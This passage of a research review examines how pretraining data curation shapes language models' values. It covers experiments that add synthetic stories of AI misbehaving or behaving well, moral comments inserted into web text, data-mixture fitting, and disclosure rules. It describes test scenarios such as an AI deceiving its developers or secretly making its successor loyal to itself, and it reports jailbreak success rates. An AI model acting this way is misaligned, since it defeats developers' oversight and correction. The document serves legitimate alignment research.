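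- The unfiltered version used the text as it was.
- For the filtered version, a list of words and phrases removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of pretraining documents, and the researchers repeated other documents to fill the gap.
- For the third version, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave, equal to about 1% of the data.
- For the fourth, they added the same amount of text in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

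The synthetic documents included mock news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots, so "stories" is only a convenient name for them.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. One answer is misaligned, meaning that the AI acts against its developers' intentions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook on AI safety.

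The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The post-trained models received no instruction about how an assistant should behave.

| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matched questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
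| Negative stories added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Positive stories added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Adding positive stories had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. Negative stories raised the rate by 6 points on the matched questions and not at all on the held-out ones. Filtering helped the base model, but most of its advantage disappeared in post-training. Filtering also made little further difference after positive stories were added.

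All four versions went through the same post-training, on about 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. On the matched questions, this narrowed the gap between the unfiltered model and the one trained with positive stories from 36 points to 22. The model trained with positive stories got slightly worse, perhaps because the safety examples in post-training covered people misusing AI rather than AI deceiving people.

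The model trained with negative stories was the most misaligned base model, yet after post-training it chose the misaligned answer less often than the unfiltered or filtered model. The researchers suggest that early exposure made bad behaviour easier to target in post-training, much as adding 4chan text made toxicity easier to suppress.

Timing complicates this explanation. The post-trained model chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time when the researchers added negative stories only in midtraining, and 46% when they added them in a final billion tokens after midtraining. Both rates are well above the unfiltered model's 35%, so negative stories can do lasting harm. In the run with negative stories throughout, the misalignment rate fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of negative stories hadn't changed. The researchers have no explanation for the drop. With one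 training run per condition, some of these results could be due to chance.

Positive stories also worked when added late in training. Adding 500 million tokens of them after midtraining brought the base model's rate below 1% and the post-trained model's to 15%, nearly as low as when positive stories were included throughout pretraining. Adding them during midtraining gave 24%. A developer could therefore try the method cheaply on an existing base model. The models with positive stories scored an average of 2 to 4 points lower on seven tests of general ability.

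### How much the test can show

A model that guesses between two answers gets 50%. The unfiltered base model's 45% and the 51% for negative stories are both near that level, so neither shows a preference for deceiving developers. The order of the answers also affected the unfiltered model the most, though the researchers reversed the options to cancel this out.

The positive stories closely matched the test. For each of the 2,671 questions, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents showing an AI in a similar situation choosing the better option, and usually explaining why it rejected the other one. A model could do well by learning which kind of answer goes with the word "AI". The held-out questions only partly address this worry, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets in the same format and they cover similar risks.

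A smaller experiment used less closely matched text, public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI. Huckleberry Finn, for instance, travels with one. These stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the targeted documents did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the stories contain fewer sentences about how an AI behaves, but it suggests that the main result depends on showing the model the situations in the test. Positive stories also hardly changed the base model's scores on five broad personality traits, although they lowered its scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy.

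The right answers are also easy to recognize. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI, chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The test can therefore measure which answer a model gives by default, but a model may know what a good AI would say and still act differently in a long task with real tools. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were too weak to be tested on such tasks.

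### Moral comments on ordinary web pages

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added short moral comments to ordinary documents instead of adding stories about AI. The comments are in the first person and follow a marker that later introduces the assistant's answers in conversation. The researchers hope the model will learn about the world from the documents and about the assistant's values from the comments.

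The procedure has four steps:

1. A classifier scored every document for harm. The researchers selected all those above a threshold and an equal amount of harmless text, together about 10% of documents.
2. Another language model wrote a comment on each selected document, guided by a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power. The comments average 53 tokens and make up only about 0.55% of the training text.
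3. The researchers inserted each comment at a random point. They prevented the rest of the document from drawing on it, so that the model would still learn the document as its author wrote it.
4. In post-training, they used 300,000 conversations in which the same language model had rewritten the assistant's answers to follow the constitution and cite its articles.

The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Some received comments from the start, some only in a late stage, and some in both. For comparison, the researchers trained an unmodified model and one that learned nothing from the documents classed as harmful.

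Minder and colleagues measured values in two ways. One was a set of 678 four-option questions in which only one option follows the constitution. The other was a set of dilemmas for an AI from an earlier study, some with a risky option such as deception. They found that only 43% of the earlier study's labels for risky behaviour were clearly correct, and used only those.

The table compares the model that had comments from the start with the unmodified one:

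| | 1.7 billion parameters, post-trained | 3 billion, base model | 3 billion, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More answers that follow the constitution | 11 points | 2.8 points | 11.5 points |
| Fewer risky choices | 2.2 points | 2.8 points | 18.2 points |

At the larger size, the post-trained model with comments followed the constitution on 66.7% of questions, compared with 55.2% for the unmodified model. Adding comments only in the late stage had little effect on either measure. Models with comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

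These differences are less certain than the headline figures suggest. Before post-training, the 2.8-point lead on the constitution could easily be chance. At the smaller size, the filtered model and the one with late comments scored 30% and 28% on the constitution questions, with overlapping margins of error, and guessing would give 25%. Models with early comments ranked values in an order that agreed with the constitution in 65% to 75% of comparisons, and the others did so in about 30%, but with only 16 values to rank, none of these figures differs significantly from chance. The margins of error cover only the choice of test questions, not how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the same model again.

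Only the larger model improved on the dilemmas, which Minder and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit grows with scale. Two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, especially because the larger model also trained on five times as much text. One type of risk was also an exception, because the unmodified model was the least likely to resist correction by people.

The wording of the comments seems to matter, as it did in the stories about valins. At the smaller model size, third-person comments and plain summaries both left scores on the constitution close to the unmodified model's, so extra synthetic text alone doesn't explain the gain.

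Filtering alone brought no clear benefit. At the larger size, the filtered model made risky choices about as often as the unmodified one. At the smaller size, it scored slightly better on the constitution, but the difference was within the noise. This was a poor test of filtering, though, because the classifier made many mistakes. When a stronger model checked 975 documents that the classifier had given the highest harm score, it confirmed 2.7% as severely harmful and judged 61% harmless. The classifier often mislabeled source code and records of who owns a web address. A more accurate filter could have a different effect.

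### Choosing a persona

Minder and colleagues interpret their results through the persona selection model, a theory Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026. On this view, a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of speaker, because working out who is speaking makes text easier to predict. Post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, or a mixture of them, as the assistant. The values available to the assistant would depend on which speakers the pretraining text contained, and so partly on how that text was curated.

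In one experiment that directly supports this, researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts to which that article applied. On average across five articles, the model pretrained with comments from the start cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the unmodified model never cited it. Specific content from pretraining had therefore carried over into the assistant's behaviour, although citing an article is very different from acting on it.

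When Minder and colleagues used the original answers in post-training instead of the rewritten ones, the early comments no longer gave the model an advantage on the dilemmas. For the model with both early and late comments, the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful) rose from 12% to 39%. Most developers don't write their post-training data to match comments in the pretraining text, so they couldn't count on the comments alone to produce these gains.

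The opposing view is that post-training largely determines a model's values and can override most of the effects of pretraining. Several results in *Alignment Pretraining* support this. Post-training removed most of the differences in dark personality traits between the four versions and turned the worst base model into the second best. When the researchers then trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions for extreme sports, all four began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and the one with positive stories was no more resistant than the others.

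OLMo 3, an open model of similar size that went through a fuller version of the same post-training, chose the misaligned answer 15% of the time. That is about as often as the model trained on positive stories, though OLMo 3 was not trained on them. Post-training may not fully explain this result, because OLMo 3 is also more capable and had different pretraining data. Still, a model can evidently reach a similar score through ordinary development.

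### What later training removes

If post-training only hid the tendencies a model acquired in pretraining, further training on something harmless might bring them back. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training its finished models on another 728 million tokens of programming exercises and multiple-choice questions. The models mostly stayed at the level they had reached after post-training and did not drift back towards their base versions. This counts against a strong form of the selection view, in which pretraining fixes a model's real values and post-training only hides them.

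In Minder and colleagues' experiments, refusals were much easier to remove than the differences in values. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the models complied with between 20% and 60% of direct harmful requests, up from about 2%. All of them also did worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but those with early comments kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored most of what the models had lost. When the researchers removed the internal direction that controls refusal, refusals fell sharply, most of all in the models with comments, but those models again kept their lead in values.

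Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from none to 60% made the models harder to jailbreak, with most of the gain coming from the first 5%, but hardly changed their scores on the constitution or the dilemmas. This suggests that refusing a harmful request and choosing the better side of a dilemma depend on partly separate mechanisms inside the model, and that pretraining has more influence on the second.

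Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". Their results don't support such a strong claim, because switching from the original answers to the rewritten ones made even the unmodified model follow the constitution more often. Those values may have already appeared somewhere in the model's 500 billion tokens of web text. But if that is enough to count as learning them in pretraining, almost any value that post-training brings out would count too, and the claim would be nearly impossible to test.

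The results of both projects better fit a weaker version of the claim, that pretraining text affects how far a given course of post-training moves a model. The comments had little effect on the base model but a large effect after suitable post-training. The negative stories made the base model worse but the post-trained model better. A developer could not have predicted the assistant's behaviour in either case by testing only the base model.

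The two projects got different results on when the text has to appear in training. Positive stories added late achieved most of the possible gain in one, while comments added late had almost no effect on values in the other. The content may explain this. The stories described the same choices that the test covered, which a model could learn quickly, while the comments dealt with web pages on every subject, so the model had to generalize from them to dilemmas about AI. Training one model on both kinds of text, early and late, would show whether broad lessons have to be taught earlier than narrow ones.

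Neither project included reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Minder and colleagues note that some companies now use about as much computing power for it as for pretraining, and that it can erode a model's earlier alignment. The advantage from positive stories shrank by more than a third during a much lighter course of post-training, so it might not last through a heavier one. Both teams have released their models, so others can test this without repeating the pretraining.

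## How curation choices are made, tested and disclosed

The two projects on values chose training text for its expected effect on a model's behaviour, but developers more often choose it for its effect on benchmark scores. Marin documents this unusually well for Datakit, the pipeline that Held described in September 2026. Datakit's 152 source datasets contain 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of that text comes from a few organizations, such as NVIDIA and Hugging Face, so Marin also inherits their choices about what to keep.

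Held's figures on deduplication seem to conflict. According to a caption, Datakit "removes most tokens during deduplication", but the summary lists only 2.13 trillion tokens removed, about 8% of the total. The smaller figure fits the 2.33 billion documents removed, which would then average about 900 tokens each, compared with 1,350 for the whole collection. If deduplication had removed more than half of the tokens, those documents would average over 5,400. The caption may mean that most of the tokens Datakit removes are removed in this step, which is true because the next step removes only 13.66 billion. That step deletes documents that share a run of 13 words with a benchmark, so that models can't memorize the answers.

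### Fitting a mixture to benchmarks

Datakit's 200 buckets combine topic and quality. An embedding model finds the topics without human labels, and the quality bands have separate thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. From just over 1,000 small training runs on different mixtures of the buckets, the team fits a regression that predicts benchmark performance. In its simplest form, such a procedure chooses the weights

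$$w^* = \arg\max_w \hat{f}(w), \qquad w_b \ge 0, \quad \sum_{b=1}^{200} w_b = 1$$

where *w_b* is the share of training text from bucket *b* and *f̂* is the predicted score.

Low-quality text can stay in the mixture at a reduced weight, which is gentler than deleting everything below a threshold. But the formula leaves out anything the benchmarks don't measure. Suppose replacing some writing about family life with science articles slightly raises the predicted score but makes the model worse at judging people's motives. If no benchmark tests that ability, the procedure will favour the replacement.

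The weights also apply to whole buckets, so if one bucket contains both hospital leaflets and patients' accounts of their illnesses, the procedure can only raise or lower the two together. Combinations of buckets are hard to study too, because 200 buckets form 19,900 pairs, far more than 1,000 runs can test separately. Results from small runs can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that a CLIP filter looked better early in training than later, and Kazdan and colleagues found that repetition harmed large models much more than small ones.

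Developers usually judge single filters by benchmark scores as well. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* recommends the high-quality subset of a web dataset because training on it raised scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, by 5.6 points over DCLM's data. In a longer run on the new dataset, a model beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU and 3.1 on a science test, but by only 0.5 on average across ten tasks. If those two tests are among the ten, the model scored about 0.4 points lower than Llama on average across the other eight. A higher average can therefore hide losses on some tasks, and none of these figures measures how the model treats different groups of people.

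Researchers could extend Marin's method beyond benchmarks by testing the same small models for stereotypes, or for how they group people and objects, and fitting a second regression to the results. This would take little extra computation because the models would already be trained. The main difficulty is that small models often score close to chance on questions about values, as Minder and colleagues' smaller models did.

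### What researchers have compared

Researchers have examined datasets far more than they have examined the models trained on them. Since the 2021 audit of C4, they have measured what filters do to school newspapers, personal websites and captioned photographs. Studies that train models on two versions of a corpus usually compare benchmark scores. The table shows what the studies described in earlier sections compared:

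| Curation choice | What researchers compared in the trained models |
|---|---|
| Quality filters for text | Benchmark scores and prediction of web text |
| Mixtures of topics and formats | Benchmark scores |
| Filters for image and caption pairs | Recognition of objects and places from different countries, and a default preference for "male" or "female" |
| Deduplication | Memorization, and differences by gender, skin tone and age |
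| Toxicity and hazard filters | Recognition and production of toxic text, and knowledge of the removed subject |
| Filtering or adding text about AI | Choices in dilemmas for an AI |

The claim that curation is underexamined is strongest for quality filters and mixtures, the first two rows. They determine much of what a language model reads, but there is almost no direct evidence of how they affect its social categories or values. The claim is weaker for captioned images and safety filters, because several teams have tested their consequences directly.

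### The cost of a controlled comparison

Each training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 AI chips, or about $50,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. Comparing two datasets requires at least one run on each, and measuring how much the results vary by chance requires several. Three runs per dataset would cost about $300,000, which helps explain why the researchers trained each version only once.

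The cost rises quickly with scale. The number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Extending an *Alignment Pretraining* run from about 550 billion tokens to K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion would make it about 27 times as long. One run would then need about 550,000 chip hours and cost nearly $1.4 million, and six runs would cost over $8 million.

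Most university groups can't afford that. They can edit a small part of the data and resume from a saved checkpoint, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, but this doesn't show what a filter does over a whole training run. Cost is a weaker excuse for large companies, which already train many trial models to choose their data. They may also test those models for bias and keep the results private.

### What developers disclose

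*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies revealed least. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall partly reflects changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators, added companies, and themselves gathered the information for six of the companies they scored. But some companies also became more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training.

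Three of the indicators cover which data processing methods a company uses, what each method is for and how the company carries it out. Others cover the mix of languages and subjects in the final data. None of the 34 indicators on the resources behind a model covers how much of each kind of data the filters removed. A company could probably satisfy all three processing indicators by describing its quality classifier without revealing whose writing it scores poorly.

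Some open developers publish much more. Marin has released its processing code, its list of sources and data from its small training runs. The Beam report estimates how much technical text a common set of rules would have removed. But Marin downloads each dataset from its original publisher, so when an author withdraws a text, nobody can rebuild exactly the same corpus.

Outsiders have to rely on indirect clues about the training data of closed models. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes one method, which examines how a model splits text into tokens. Developers usually build the token vocabulary from common character sequences, so it can reveal which languages or kinds of text were common in the data used to build it. That data may differ from the model's training data, and Shankar stresses that all such results are estimates.

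Copyright lawsuits may discourage openness about training data. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* argues that these lawsuits give companies a reason to be vague, because a vague disclosure is easier to defend in court. It also notes that a California law on training data transparency took effect in January 2026.

### The European Union's template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must include. One stated aim is to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its training data is, so that they can protect people from discrimination and respect cultural diversity.

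The required information is poorly suited to that aim. Developers report the size of their text data in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range would include both TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens and a corpus more than a hundred times larger. Developers must list large public datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, but they don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. They must describe regional or demographic characteristics of the data as a whole only if that information is relevant and readily available.

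The template reveals even less about filters. The European Commission says it protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as confidential business information. Developers must describe in general terms how they remove illegal content, but that section doesn't cover data selection meant to make a model more capable, which would normally include the use of a quality classifier.

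As a partial exception, a developer that uses only part of a large public dataset, such as Common Crawl, must describe its general approach to selecting that part. The section on data from a developer's own crawler has no equivalent requirement. In either case, the summary gives the size of the data after filtering but not before, so readers can't calculate what share was kept.

Compliance was poor at first. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the five documents on up to 242 points. Apertus, a Swiss open model, got the best grades, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Phi-4 got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness,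 partly because Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it follows privacy law.

Even top grades provide little information about curation, because only 17 of the 242 points concern data processing. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, reported in March that the leading developers still had no summaries, although some had included "a paragraph or two" about training data in other model documentation.

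The Commission couldn't enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Stricter enforcement would produce more summaries, but the template would still let developers leave out most of what they know about their filters.

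### The case for more study

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can't make AI systems reliably do what people want without understanding how training data shapes them. Two networks can do equally well on their training data but work differently inside, and so behave differently in new situations. Tests that don't cover those situations can miss such differences.

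They illustrate the problem with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. Suppose that a network could learn either a simple solution or a more complex one that fits the data slightly better. Given *n* examples, Bayesian inference favours the simple solution for as long as, approximately,

$$\frac{n}{\ln n} < \frac{\lambda_{\text{complex}} - \lambda_{\text{simple}}}{L_{\text{simple}} - L_{\text{complex}}}$$

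where *λ* measures a solution's complexity and *L* its average error. If the complexities differ by 10 and the errors by 0.01, the simple solution wins until there are about 9,100 examples.

This suggests one way a filter could strengthen a stereotype. Suppose the simple solution is the stereotype, and all of its extra error comes from people who don't fit it. If a filter removes half the examples of those people, the difference in error falls to about 0.005, and the stereotype is now favored until there are about 19,800 examples.

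The theory describes Bayesian inference, whereas developers train models by gradual adjustment. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small network similar to a language model also moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one during training. But they don't test any pretraining filters, and most of the methods they discuss for shaping a model's behaviour are post-training methods. Their argument supports research on training data in general more than it supports the claim that curation in particular needs attention.

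They also answer two objections. To the objection that developers have made great progress by trial and error, without a theory, they reply that early steam engines worked without one too, but engineers needed thermodynamics to keep them safe at higher pressures. They accept the second objection, that the link between data and behaviour may be too complicated to understand, as a possibility, but point out that researchers have already found interpretable structure inside large models. Neither objection counts against simply comparing models trained with and without a filter, which needs no general theory.

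### The case for concentrating on later training

Post-training is much cheaper to change than pretraining because a developer that discovers a bias can add examples and repeat a short stage of training instead of starting again. But in *Alignment Pretraining*, ordinary post-training removed only part of the effect of the positive stories. Developers can also correct only the faults they notice, so a company that tests its model only on Western landmarks has no reason to add examples of the Milad Tower.

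The effects of filters are also hard to predict, as the mixed results on CLIP filtering and gender showed. Adding stories about misbehaving AI had mixed effects too, so developers shouldn't assume that removing objectionable text will improve a model's values. They also have reason to test the filters they already use, because they can tell little about side effects from good intentions or benchmark scores.

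Using pretraining data to set values also raises a political problem, because a few employees could decide which moral views a model absorbs, and users would have no practical way to see or reverse the decision. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explicitly leave aside whose purposes should guide an AI. More research on curation could help those employees shape a model's values more effectively without making them more accountable.

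Developers already have much of the power to shape values, even if they never set out to use it, because they have to choose the benchmarks that determine a mixture and the reference text that defines quality. A copy of GPT-3's filter gave lower scores to newspapers from rural schools, although nothing in OpenAI's description of the filter called for that. Developers could let outsiders check for such effects by publishing retention rates by topic, language and type of website, without releasing the filter itself. They could report these rates in the EU template's optional field for other information about data processing.
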